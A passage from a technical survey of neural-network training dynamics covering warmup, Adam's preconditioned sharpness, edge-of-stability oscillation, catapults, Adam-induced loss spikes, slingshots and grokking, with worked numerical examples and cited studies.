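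Adam rescales each direction, so its stability depends on the *preconditioned sharpness*, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after the same rescaling. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, give its limit as

(2/η − γ) · (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where γ is the weight-decay coefficient. With β₁ = 0.9 this is about 38/η. They trained GPT-style language models with AdamW and a WSD schedule at three learning rates. The preconditioned sharpness fell during warmup, stayed near the limit during the constant phase, and rose again during the decay. Anyone who used sharpness to mark off training stages would find three of them here, with boundaries that the engineers had chosen.

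However, part of the early fall in curvature happens without any warmup. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, trained a language model with 70 million weights at several constant learning rates. The curvature fell at first, then began to rise at the same loss regardless of the learning rate or initialization. About 20 per cent of the total reduction in loss happened while the curvature was falling.

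They explain the turn with a network of two weights. With input and target both equal to 1, its loss is

f(u, v) = (1 − uv)²

Suppose training starts near zero with u = v. The sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, is then 2 − 2uv until uv reaches ½, and 6uv − 2 afterwards. It falls from 2 to 1 while the loss falls from 1 to ¼, then climbs to 4 at the minimum. The network approaches the same solution throughout, and a small learning rate affects only how many steps this takes. A fall in sharpness caused by the learning rate should follow 38/η (or 2/η for SGD), while one caused by the loss landscape should end at a fixed loss. During an ordinary warmup, the two kinds of fall overlap.

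Alimisis and colleagues turn this link between curvature and loss into a theory of warmup. They assume that the curvature at any point is at most H₀ + H₁(f − f*), where f* is the lowest possible loss and H₀ and H₁ are constants. The largest safe learning rate then grows as the loss falls. Riabinin, Veprikov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Warm-Up Come From?*, add a quadratic term, which fits their measurements over a whole run better than a straight line. For Muon and related optimizers that fix the size of each update, they derive a learning rate proportional to

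Δ / (K₀ + K₁Δ + K₂Δ²), with Δ = f − f*

This learning rate rises until Δ falls to √(K₀/K₂) and then decreases, so a single formula produces both warmup and decay. The proof assumes that the loss is star-convex, meaning that along the straight line from any point to the global minimum, the loss stays below the linear interpolation between its values at the two ends. Apart from the global minimum, a star-convex loss has no worse local minima where training could pause. The need for warmup is therefore not evidence that the network passes from one phase to another.

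### Adam's first steps

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond*, attributed the problem to the optimizer state. Adam divides each step by √v̂, and at the first step v̂ is the square of a single gradient. If that gradient is normally distributed around zero, it is often close enough to zero for 1/√v̂ to have infinite variance. They tested this on a German-to-English translation model, whose training loss stalled at about 10 without warmup and fell below 3 with it. When they froze the weights for the first 2,000 steps while Adam collected squared gradients, the model then trained without warmup and its loss did not stall.

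Their remedy, RAdam, multiplies early updates by a factor that grows as more data enters the average. For β₂ = 0.999, the factor is about 0.21 at step 100 and 0.65 at step 1,000. A linear warmup over 2,000 steps is fairly similar, with factors of 0.05 and 0.5. Ma and Yarats (2021), in *On the Adequacy of Untuned Warmup for Adaptive Optimization*, found that a plain linear warmup over 2/(1 − β₂) steps worked about as well as RAdam in typical settings.

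Ma and Yarats also rejected the explanation, arguing that the size of the whole update matters more than the variance of one factor in it. At the first step, for instance, every weight moves by about η however small its gradient, so the factor's infinite variance does not carry over to the update. But early in training Adam lacks information about which gradients are reliable, so a weight whose gradient is pure noise moves as far as one with a strong and consistent gradient.

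This shortage of data does not last long enough to explain most warmups. If gradients are normally distributed with constant variance, √v̂ is typically within 7 per cent of its true value after 100 steps at β₂ = 0.999. Many language models use β₂ = 0.95, as in the GPT-2 runs of Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi. The average then covers so few steps that its typical error settles at about 11 per cent. It gets close to this level within 40 steps, and the preconditioning hardly becomes more reliable over the next several thousand. Real gradients change quickly early in training, however, which could prolong the problem.

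Adam's other average has a larger effect on the first few updates. When successive gradients are independent noise, averaging ten of them makes most of the noise cancel, but the first average contains only one. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi calculate that this makes the update at step t larger than later ones by a factor of

√((1 + β₁ᵗ) / (1 − β₁ᵗ))

With β₁ = 0.9, that is 4.4 at the first step, 1.4 at the tenth and 1.1 at the twentieth. To test whether these large updates make warmup necessary, they switched to a variant of the Lion optimizer, which moves every weight by the same amount at every step. The run with warmup still ended with a lower loss. Fixing the angle through which each neuron's weights turn at every step narrowed the gap but did not close it.

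The remaining factor was that, early in training, gradients from different examples push the weights in similar directions, so an update of a given size changes the network's internal signals much more than it would later. With fixed angles, a longer momentum average and a correction that shrinks the first updates, the best run used no warmup. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi still recommend a short warmup because they tested these changes only on small models.

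### Shorter, automatic and hidden warmups

Other methods shorten the warmup or tie it to the loss. Kalra and Barkeshli start with a learning rate near the limit of stability, which saves steps and sometimes makes warmup unnecessary. They also propose a different starting value for Adam's squared-gradient average, which has benefits similar to those of warmup. Alimisis and colleagues multiply the peak rate by C/L while the loss L is above a threshold C. With C = 4 and an initial loss of 10, training starts at 40 per cent of the peak rate and reaches the peak when the loss falls to 4. On language models with 70 to 410 million weights, this did about as well as a tuned linear warmup, and both did better than no warmup. Riabinin and colleagues matched or beat the best hand-tuned warmup with Muon, Lion and normalized SGD.

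Loss-controlled warmups make training curves harder to interpret. In ordinary runs, a bend that always appears at the same loss but at different steps would suggest a property of the loss landscape. Under the rule of Alimisis and colleagues, the learning rate stops rising at the loss C in every run, so the schedule could also cause such a bend.

Some runs also contain a warmup that does not appear in their schedule. Engineers often reduce the learning rate of a wider network in proportion to its width, under a scheme called μP, so that settings tuned on a small model carry over. The variant that works best in practice raises the weight-decay coefficient by the same factor. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, show that this combination makes updates smaller relative to the weights only at the start of training. Later,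 weight decay brings their relative size back to what it would have been without the reduction in learning rate. A wide and a narrow network can therefore have the same scheduled warmup but develop at different speeds early in training.

*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that warmups lasting 1 to 5 per cent of training led to instabilities and noisy loss curves across network widths, and that the curves became noticeably smoother at 10 per cent. In *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence*, Liu, Ge and colleagues (2025) prove that in some special cases warmup makes gradient descent over T steps converge faster by a factor proportional to T.

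### What a reader may mistake for a stage

Warmup can leave several marks on early training curves, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Mark | Likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bend in the loss at the end of warmup | The learning rate stops rising | Measured as a plateau after very short warmups, only expected after long ones |
| Temporary rise in the loss | The learning rate exceeds the limit of stability | Measured |
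| Fall in sharpness | The rising rate, together with the early fall in loss | Measured |
| Jump in the weight norm | Larger updates and a higher equilibrium norm | Only expected |

The clearest measurements of the first two come from Zhou and colleagues, who cut the warmup to 16 steps on language models with 93 and 170 million weights. At all five peak learning rates, from about 0.0005 to 0.008, the loss stopped falling around the end of the warmup. Before the plateau it often spiked, and the spikes were higher at larger rates. Their explanation is that one step of size η is guaranteed to lower the loss only by an amount proportional to

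η(1 − ηΛ/2)

where Λ is the preconditioned sharpness along the step. This shrinks to zero as η approaches 2/Λ. The formula is a lower bound on progress, so it allows a plateau without predicting one. Zhou and colleagues also tracked the ordinary sharpness, which jumped after the first update and then dropped steeply. This agrees with their account, but for AdamW the preconditioned sharpness would have been the more direct test.

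After a warmup of thousands of steps, the bend should be much gentler. The loss falls at a speed equal to the slope of the landscape times η, and η doesn't jump at the end of a linear ramp. The curve only loses the extra acceleration from the rising rate. Thermal loss adds a small corner because it grows during the ramp and then levels off. In the GPT-2 runs that Liu and colleagues used to derive thermal loss, it would have risen by 0.066 over 2,000 steps, which is hard to see while the total loss is falling by several units. A sharp corner at the end of a long warmup therefore probably has another cause, such as instability.

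According to a formula that Kosson, Welborn and colleagues use for AdamW, growth from the updates balances shrinkage from weight decay at a weight norm proportional to √(η/λ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay coefficient. Quadrupling the learning rate therefore doubles this equilibrium norm. But the norm takes about 1/(2ηλ) steps to adjust, or 5,000 steps for η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, so it should keep rising smoothly long after a typical warmup has ended. If the updates resemble a random walk, they add to the squared norm in proportion to η², and seven eighths of what they add during the ramp comes in its second half. The norm could therefore seem to start rising sharply midway through warmup, although nothing in particular happens there.

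Too short a warmup can also change the solution that training reaches. In a small image classifier, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi found that the lasting damage from large early updates correlated best with the number of dead ReLU units, which output zero for every input. The weights of a dead unit can vary without affecting the loss, so they contribute nothing to the local learning coefficient (LLC). Two runs that differ only in their warmup may therefore end with different LLCs because one lost some units in the first few hundred steps.

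## Catapults and oscillation at the edge of stability

After a very short warmup, the loss can shoot up for a few steps and then come down again. Smaller bumps appear later in training even if the learning rate stays constant, often together with a bend in the loss curve. Both the spike and the bumps can come from steps that are too long for the curvature of the loss. They occur even in full-batch gradient descent, so they do not require minibatch noise.

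### The largest stable step

Take the loss ½ax², where a is the curvature. The gradient is ax, so one step of gradient descent gives

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηa)xₜ

If ηa is below 1, x approaches the minimum from one side. Between 1 and 2, each step jumps across the minimum but lands closer to it. Above 2, each step lands farther from the minimum than it started, so the largest stable curvature is 2/η. With η = 0.1, this limit is 20. At a curvature of 25, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηa = −1.5 and the loss by 2.25. Ten steps multiply the loss by about 3,300.

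In a quadratic loss with many weights, each eigenvector of the Hessian follows this rule separately. A single eigenvalue above 2/η makes the run diverge, so stability depends on the largest eigenvalue, the sharpness. Minibatch noise raises the loss even when every eigenvalue is below 2/η. By Liu and colleagues' formula, the thermal loss of SGD in a direction with ηa = 1.9 is 20 times that in a flat direction.

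### A catapult with two weights

On a quadratic the growth never stops, because the curvature is the same everywhere. In a neural network the curvature depends on the weights, and this can save the run. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, worked out how for a linear network with one hidden layer. With a single hidden unit, an input of 1 and a target of 0, the network has two weights, the output f = uv and the loss ½f². Let K = u² + v², which equals the sharpness wherever the loss is zero. One step of gradient descent then gives exactly

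fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηKₜ + η²fₜ²) fₜ

Kₜ₊₁ = Kₜ − ηfₜ²(4 − ηKₜ)

While f is small, it follows the quadratic rule with curvature K, and K hardly changes. If K exceeds 2/η, f grows until the f² in the second equation starts to pull K down. Once K has fallen far enough, f shrinks again. A run that starts at u = 5 and v = 0.02 with η = 0.1 goes like this:

| Step | Loss | K (limit: 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 25.0 |
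| 4 | 0.13 | 25.0 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 24.2 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 21.6 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 15.3 |
| 14 | 0.08 | 12.9 |
| 16 | 0.0005 | 12.8 |

Lewkowycz and colleagues call this a *catapult*. The loss rises about 1,600-fold and then nearly vanishes, while the sharpness falls by half, but the solution is of the same type as before. The minima of this loss form two crossing lines, u = 0 and v = 0. The run starts next to the minimum at (5, 0) and ends at about (3.6, 0), on the same line. At both points the network outputs zero and the local learning coefficient (LLC) is 1/2. The catapult is a schedule-induced event, since at η = 0.05, where the sharpness limit is 40, the run would have settled near (5, 0) without one.

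For wide networks of this kind, Lewkowycz and colleagues found three ranges of learning rate. Below 2/K₀, where K₀ is the initial curvature, the loss falls from the start. Between 2/K₀ and 4/K₀ a catapult occurs, and above 4/K₀ training diverges, though ReLU networks trained successfully at rates up to about 12/K₀. In a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the loss rose and fell in fewer than ten steps. They call the three ranges phases and the boundaries between them phase transitions. These transitions occur when the learning rate crosses a threshold, so they are not Bayesian phase transitions. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) reports that catapults also lead to flatter minima in linear classifiers with a logistic loss.

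### How training reaches the limit by itself

A catapult at the start of training requires an initial sharpness above 2/η. Later in training, sharpness tends to rise to 2/η even at a constant learning rate. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained many kinds of network with gradients from the whole training set. As long as the sharpness was below 2/η, it nearly always kept rising, which they called *progressive sharpening*. They could not explain this effect, which was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks.

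The sharpness of a VGG-type image classifier rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 under gradient flow. To stay below the stability limit throughout, gradient descent would need a learning rate η under 0.0009 and at least 16,600 steps. At η = 0.16, where the limit is only 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

When the sharpness reaches 2/η, the weights begin to oscillate along the sharpest direction and the loss may jump. Training then usually enters the regime called the *edge of stability*, where the sharpness hovers at or just above this limit and the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer stretches. A plot of sharpness therefore rises and then levels off, and the learning rate determines both when the plateau begins and how high it is. In many of the networks, runs at different learning rates followed the same path through weight space until each reached its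 own limit.

Cohen and colleagues also cut the learning rate of one run from 0.01 to 0.0067 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness had stayed at about 200, and it immediately started rising toward the new limit of 300. This may be why several of the learning-rate decay studies found that sharpness increased as the rate fell.

The two-weight model does not reproduce this plateau. Its sharpness ended at 12.8, far below the limit of 20. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note that the sharpness of matrix factorization and other well-understood models often ends further below the limit than that of deep networks. They constructed a simple function whose final sharpness is close to 2/η and proved why it ends there.

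### How oscillation limits the sharpness

In 2023, Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee explained why gradient descent doesn't diverge at the edge of stability. Their mechanism, which they called *self-stabilization*, is closely related to the entropic force. In the valley c(y) + ½a(y)x², the gradient along y includes the term ½a′(y)x², which pushes y toward lower curvature whenever x is away from zero. A quadratic approximation omits this term because a′ is a third derivative of the loss. With entropic forces, minibatch noise keeps x away from zero, but at the edge of stability the instability does so without noise. When the curvature rises past 2/η, x oscillates with growing amplitude, and the term in x² grows until it drives the curvature back below 2/η. The oscillation then dies down and the cycle begins again.

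The individual cycles are hard to predict, especially when several directions oscillate at once. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore modelled only the time-averaged path, which they call a *central flow*. They chose the size of the oscillation so that the sharpness stays exactly at the limit. In the valley, suppose that the floor falls with slope b and the curvature grows with y. The two forces on y cancel when the average of x² is

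2b / a′(y)

The oscillation adds half the curvature times the average of x² to the loss. At the edge of stability the curvature is 2/η, so the extra loss is the average of x² divided by η.

In this valley, progress stops because the only way down leads to higher curvature. A real network has many other directions. Its central flow is gradient flow without the component that would push the sharpness past the limit. The loss along this flow therefore never rises, but it falls no faster than it would without the limit. The learning rate affects this path in two separate ways, by setting the speed of travel and by limiting which region of weight space the optimizer can reach.

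Decaying the learning rate lets the weights enter sharper regions, so weights in the valley could move downhill again. This would lower the loss even without minibatch noise, so the drop would not be part of the thermal loss. The size of this effect in practice is less clear. When Kaichao You and colleagues trained an image classifier with exact gradients, decaying the learning rate brought almost no benefit.

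Cohen and colleagues compared central flows with actual training on several architectures, including a vision transformer (a transformer for images) trained on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. The transformer's sharpness reached the limit of 200 at about step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue did so at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the actual training path and predicted both the smoothed loss and the size of the oscillations. A researcher tracking this run's eigenvalues could mark two boundaries between stages, but both would move if the learning rate changed. The derivation of the flow is informal and covers only full-batch training. Its predictions were less accurate at very large learning rates, and large loss spikes could also make them inaccurate.

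### Adam's version of the edge

Adam's stability limit applies to the preconditioned sharpness and is about 38/η at β₁ = 0.9. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) derives this limit by treating Adam's average of squared gradients as constant, which turns Adam into gradient descent with momentum and a fixed rescaling.

In full-batch training with the real Adam, the preconditioned sharpness did settle around this value. The ordinary sharpness usually kept rising, because Adam has a second way to restore stability. Growing oscillations produce large gradients, which increase the average of squared gradients and so shorten Adam's steps in the unstable direction. At a small learning rate, this was enough to restore stability, and the weights kept moving into sharper regions. At a larger rate, both kinds of sharpness fell, much as in a catapult.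 A plateau in the preconditioned sharpness is therefore compatible with quite different movements of the weights.

Adam can even reach an edge of stability on a quadratic, where the curvature never changes. Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, prove this for the simplest cases. When Adam is stable the gradients shrink, so it divides by a smaller number and its steps become longer relative to the gradient. When it is unstable the gradients grow and the opposite happens. This feedback moves Adam toward the limit from both sides. (Adam's average also lags behind the gradients, which can cause much larger spikes.)

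Fong and Yang found that the curvature along Adam's own direction of movement follows the stability limit more closely than the preconditioned sharpness. In a small image network at η = 0.01, the preconditioned sharpness was typically 2.5 times the limit, while the curvature along the direction of movement was within 2 per cent of it. Successive gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions for long stretches, both in small networks and in a GPT-2 model with 355 million weights. Fong and Yang trained the GPT-2 model on only 64 text sequences so that every step could use all the data.

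Much of the movement at the edge therefore cancels out. In the small network at η = 0.001, Fong and Yang measured the loss halfway between successive weight settings. Late in training, it was about a third lower than the loss at the weights, and without momentum it was about half as high. The loss at the midpoint kept falling while the height of the oscillation above it stayed constant. After they decayed the learning rate, runs that had been at the edge returned to it, at a limit that had risen as the learning rate fell.

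### Minibatch training

With minibatches, the sharpness of the full loss usually levels off below 2/η, and the level is lower for smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a quantity that does settle at 2/η for SGD at every batch size they tried. They call it *Batch Sharpness*:

E[gᵀHg] / E[‖g‖²]

Here g is the gradient of one minibatch, H is the Hessian of that minibatch's loss, and E is the average over minibatches.

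A one-weight example shows why small batches lower the limit. Suppose that half the training examples have the loss āx² and the other half have zero loss. Their curvatures are 2ā and 0, so the full loss has curvature ā. With one example per step, Batch Sharpness is 2ā, since examples with zero gradient contribute nothing to it. The squared error changes on average by a factor of

½ + ½(1 − 2ηā)²

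This is greater than 1 once ā exceeds 1/η, so SGD becomes unstable at half the sharpness at which full-batch gradient descent does. Andreyev and Beneventano left open what limits the full-batch sharpness in real networks, and *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes a mechanism.

SGD weights also bounce because gradients are noisy, and this can look like instability. Andreyev and Beneventano distinguish the two by raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch. Bouncing from noise gets larger and settles again. If Batch Sharpness has already reached 2/η, the change sets off a catapult. Catapults also happened without intervention, when a chance run of unusually sharp minibatches made the weights overshoot. Batch Sharpness then shot up, dropped, and climbed back to the limit. A different order of the data would presumably move the resulting bump in the loss to another point in training.

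Momentum makes the limit depend strongly on batch size. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that for SGD with momentum β, Batch Sharpness settles at 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and 2(1 + β)/η for large ones. With β = 0.9 these are 0.2/η and 3.8/η, a 19-fold difference. Sharpness could therefore start rising again at a constant learning rate if a run increases its batch size partway through.

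For Adam, Cohen and colleagues found in 2022 that smaller batches and larger learning rates lowered the preconditioned sharpness of a ResNet-50 midway through training on ImageNet. Those experiments did not yield an exact rule like the one for SGD, and Fong and Yang still list minibatch noise as an open problem for their theory.

### Why the posterior has no such limit

These thresholds depend on the learning rate, but the posterior at a fixed sample size does not. The stability limit rises from 20 to 40 when η falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and it disappears under gradient flow. Higher curvature lowers a solution's posterior probability gradually, with no cutoff. Each direction of curvature a adds ½ log a to the free energy of a minimum, so a solution that is four times as sharp in one direction has half the probability, other things being equal.

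Arguably, SGD behaves a little like a posterior whose temperature is proportional to η, and that temperature can cause a Bayesian transition. Full-batch gradient descent reaches the edge of stability without this effect, because it has no minibatch noise and its temperature on this account is therefore zero at every learning rate. With minibatches, the two effects are harder to separate because η and the batch size influence both the temperature and the sharpness. A bend that appears just as the sharpness reaches its limit should therefore count as a schedule-induced event unless separate evidence shows that the solution changed.

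### Catapults into another basin

An event caused by the optimizer can still change the solution. The *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) describe a catapult as a move to a different region of the loss landscape. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, attribute the start of a spike to an overshoot that takes the weights out of their current basin. If the network computes something different in the new basin, the event is not merely an artefact of the learning rate.

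A function of one weight shows how this could happen. Let the loss be the smaller of 12.5x² and 2.5(x − 3)². It has a sharp well at x = 0, with curvature 25, and a wider one at x = 3, with curvature 5, and it is zero at the bottom of both. Gradient descent from x = 0.01 with η = 0.05 settles at 0. With η = 0.1 it oscillates more and more widely around 0 until the twelfth step lands at x = 1.30, beyond the ridge between the wells, and then it settles at 3. The loss rises to about 9 and falls again, much as it did in the two-weight model, where the weights never left their original line of minima, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the loss curve alone.

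The posterior has no transition between these wells. Both have zero loss and an LLC of 1/2, so the two leading terms of their free energies are equal. If the prior is about the same in both, the wider well is √5 (about 2.2) times as probable at every sample size. But gradient descent with η = 0.1 cannot stay in the sharp well unless it lands exactly on the minimum. Lowering η to 0.05 afterwards would not bring the weights back, because both wells are then stable. This is an artificial counterexample to the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis that every dynamical transition between phases has a Bayesian transition behind it. Chen and colleagues proposed that hypothesis after experiments on a small model at a single, low learning rate, where catapults may never have occurred.

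The limit can also delay a change of solution. If every minimum in a better phase is sharper than 2/η, gradient descent cannot settle there until the learning rate decays. The schedule then determines when the network reaches that phase, even if the posterior has favoured it all along. Adam is less restricted because it can take shorter steps in sharp directions.

It is unclear how often catapults change the solution a real network finds. Lewkowycz and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at different initial learning rates, keeping the product of learning rate and number of steps the same, then brought every run to the same final rate. The most accurate runs had started in the catapult range, which suggests that they had learned something different. But greater minibatch noise before the decay might also explain the difference, and a simpler convolutional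 network showed no such advantage. The catapults also happened within the first few steps, when the networks had learned almost nothing. They may have influenced which solution training found, but they could not have replaced one learned solution with another.

Catapults in the middle of training, such as those Andreyev and Beneventano observed with SGD, are better candidates for a switch between valleys. The sharpness curves show that the weights reached a flatter point, but that point could equally well be in the same valley.

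## Loss spikes and slingshots caused by Adam's running averages

A catapult starts when the loss is too sharply curved for the learning rate. Adam can produce a similar spike even when the learning rate and curvature stay the same, because its steps also depend on v, the running average of squared gradients. As the gradients shrink during training, v shrinks too, and the steps grow relative to the gradient until they are too long for the curvature and the loss spikes.

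### How fast the steps can grow

Adam multiplies its averaged gradient by η/(√v + ε), the effective step. Suppose that the gradients drop to almost nothing and that ε is negligible. Each step then multiplies v by β₂ and √v by √β₂, so the effective step doubles after

2 ln 2 / ln(1/β₂)

steps. That is about 1,386 steps at β₂ = 0.999, 138 at 0.99 and 27 at 0.95. If the preconditioned sharpness starts at a quarter of the stability limit, it reaches the limit after two doublings, which takes about 2,800 steps at β₂ = 0.999 and 54 at 0.95.

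The effective step cannot grow faster than this, because new squared gradients only add to v. If the gradients shrink more slowly than by a factor of √β₂ per step, v falls in proportion to their squares, and the effective step doubles each time the gradients halve.

### A spike where the curvature never changes

Bai and colleagues ran Adam on the loss ½θ², which has a curvature of 1 everywhere. Gradient descent converges on this loss at any learning rate below 2. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, Adam's loss fell steadily at much smaller learning rates and then rose abruptly by many orders of magnitude. At every learning rate η, the spike began when η/√v reached about 38, which is Adam's stability limit for β₁ = 0.9. With a smaller η, √v had to fall further before the spike began.

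In one of these runs, the effective step crossed the limit at step 782. The gradients began to grow, but v kept shrinking by nearly the full factor β₂ at each step until step 845. Over those 63 steps √v fell by 27 per cent, which left the effective step about 37 per cent above the limit. By then the gradients were large enough to push v up again, which shortened the steps, and the loss came back down.

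The delay arises because v rises only when the current squared gradient exceeds it. When training crosses the limit, the gradient is far smaller than √v, so it has to grow a long way before v rises. If the average is slow, the gradient must be even larger to change v much. To double v in a single step, the gradient must be about 32 times √v at β₂ = 0.999, but only 4.6 times √v at β₂ = 0.95. A lower β₂ therefore lets v fall toward the limit sooner but also recover sooner. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, Adam oscillated around the limit without a spike.

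Lowering the learning rate during training may not prevent instability. For Adam without momentum, Bai and colleagues prove that a rate falling as a power of the step number, with an exponent between 0 and 1, cannot keep Adam stable throughout if β₂ is close enough to 1. The learning rate falls too slowly to offset the exponential decay of v.

This example has only one phase, so the spike is purely a schedule-induced event.

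### Predicting spikes in networks

In a network with many weights, the loss can keep falling after the preconditioned sharpness has crossed the limit, because the movement is still mostly in stable directions. Bai and colleagues therefore measure the curvature along the gradient. For plain gradient descent with gradient g and Hessian H, a step raises the loss if, approximately,

gᵀHg / ‖g‖² > 2/η

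For Adam, they replace H with the Hessian after Adam's rescaling, including a factor for momentum that brings the limit back to 2/η.

They tested this on a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units, trained on 200 examples with β₂ = 0.999. The ordinary sharpness soon levelled off, while the preconditioned sharpness kept rising as v decayed and crossed the limit at step 179. The loss did not spike until step 184, when the curvature along the gradient also crossed the limit, and it began falling again at step 206. In a smaller network, the preconditioned sharpness exceeded the limit ten times, but the loss spiked only seven times, always when the curvature along the gradient was also too high.

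For gradient descent, the criterion is almost the definition of a rising loss, so its success is unsurprising. It is a more meaningful test for Adam, which moves along a rescaled average of past gradients. The measure shows when a spike starts but not why the curvature rose. The decay of v before the spike and the effect of changing Adam's settings are better evidence for the cause.

Both kinds of evidence also appear in language models. Bai and colleagues trained a transformer with about 10 million weights on synthetic sequences, using warmup and a cosine decay, and its loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, v for the embeddings and part of the attention layers shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step, almost exactly β₂. Minibatch noise often pushed the curvature along the gradient briefly over the limit without a spike. All seven spikes matched periods when the curvature stayed above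 the limit for three consecutive steps. This refined measure uses the value from the following step, so it detects spikes slightly late.

### The roles of β₂ and ε

Retraining the same transformer with β₂ = 0.9 greatly reduced the spikes. Bai and colleagues also trained a language model with 187 million weights on 100 billion tokens. Its loss spiked several times at β₂ = 0.999, despite gradient clipping, and less often at 0.9 and 0.85. In the one spike they examined closely, gradients in some layers had become very small shortly beforehand. They acknowledge that the shape of the loss probably also contributes to spikes in large models.

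Raising ε works differently, by lowering the maximum effective step, η/ε. With η = 0.001 and the usual ε = 10⁻⁸, this maximum is 100,000, far above the limit of 38 for a curvature of 1. Bai and colleagues kept the same η on the loss ½θ² and raised ε to 10⁻³, which lowers the maximum to 1. The spikes disappeared, and the loss fell as low as 10⁻³⁰⁰. This rules out rounding error as the cause of the original spikes, since the computer could represent far smaller losses.

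The two-layer network needed a larger ε, and raising it to 0.1 at step 184 suppressed the spike. For a direction of curvature a, the cap guarantees stability at β₁ = 0.9 only if ε is at least ηa/38, so a value that works on one problem can be too small on another. A large ε can also slow training, because Adam no longer lengthens its steps when gradients are small.

The AdaGrad optimizer cannot produce this kind of spike. It divides the learning rate by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients, and that sum never falls. With a constant learning rate, its effective step size therefore cannot grow, and when it minimized ½θ², its loss did not spike.

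### Slingshots

A repeating version of this pattern appears late in the training of classifiers. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, trained a six-layer fully connected network on 200 CIFAR-10 images, using all the images at every step and no weight decay. Long after the network classified every image correctly, the norm of its last-layer weights began to grow rapidly. The training loss then spiked and the norm levelled off, until the cycle began again. They called each cycle a *slingshot*. The norm rises in steps over time, although neither the data nor the learning rate changes at those steps.

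Thilak and colleagues found slingshots in transformers, convolutional networks and even deep linear networks when they used Adam or RMSProp, which also divides by a running average of squared gradients. They found none with AdaGrad or SGD. The network's features, the inputs to its last layer, changed little while the norm grew, but changed rapidly around the spike.

They also linked slingshots to grokking. In a two-layer transformer learning division modulo a prime, training accuracy was high by about step 300, but accuracy on new examples began to improve only after 100,000 steps. Without weight decay or other explicit regularization, this late improvement occurred almost only around slingshots. Raising ε to 10⁻⁵ removed the slingshots, and the network still had not generalized after 500,000 steps.

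The ε experiment does not establish that slingshots cause grokking, because a larger ε also slows training. When gradients are as small as 3 × 10⁻⁹, which later researchers measured just before slingshots, Adam moves a weight by up to 0.23η per step at ε = 10⁻⁸ but only 0.0003η at ε = 10⁻⁵. The network may have failed to generalize simply because its weights had almost stopped changing. With weight decay, Thilak and colleagues also obtained comparable generalization much sooner and without clear slingshots.

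### Grokking without slingshots

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave stronger evidence that grokking does not need slingshots. They trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the possible pairs, AdamW and strong weight decay. Many of these models grokked without any slingshots. Two-layer models did show slingshots, which made their curves harder to interpret.

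The researchers worked out how the one-layer network adds. It represents each number as angles on several circles and turns addition into rotation. They measured how well the network would perform at each checkpoint if it used only the frequencies this method uses. In their main run, the network had memorized the training pairs by step 1,400. Its performance using only those frequencies then improved for about 8,000 steps, while the ordinary test loss hardly moved. The test loss dropped suddenly only after step 9,400, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorized solution.

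*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into networks' internal workings, still describes grokking in these terms. The sudden rise in test accuracy in the one-layer models therefore reflects a gradual change in how the network computes its answers. The rise also fits the view that weight decay drives the process, since these models did not grok without weight decay or some other suitable regularization. Nanda and colleagues suggested that slingshots might substitute for regularization in runs without weight decay.

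They also produced slingshots in a one-layer model by calculating its loss with fewer digits of precision, which suggested that rounding was involved.

### Rounding in the softmax

The scores that a softmax turns into probabilities are called logits. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, describe the rounding problem in terms of the margin m, the amount by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the combined logits of the others. In exact arithmetic the loss is

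log(1 + e^(−m))

and its gradient with respect to the correct logit is −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)). Standard software obtains this gradient by computing the probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and subtracting 1. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a number smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ disappears when added to 1. Once m exceeds about 16.6, the computed probability is therefore exactly 1, and the loss and the correct logit's gradient are exactly 0. The gradients of the wrong logits remain slightly positive, because the software computes them without adding anything to 1.

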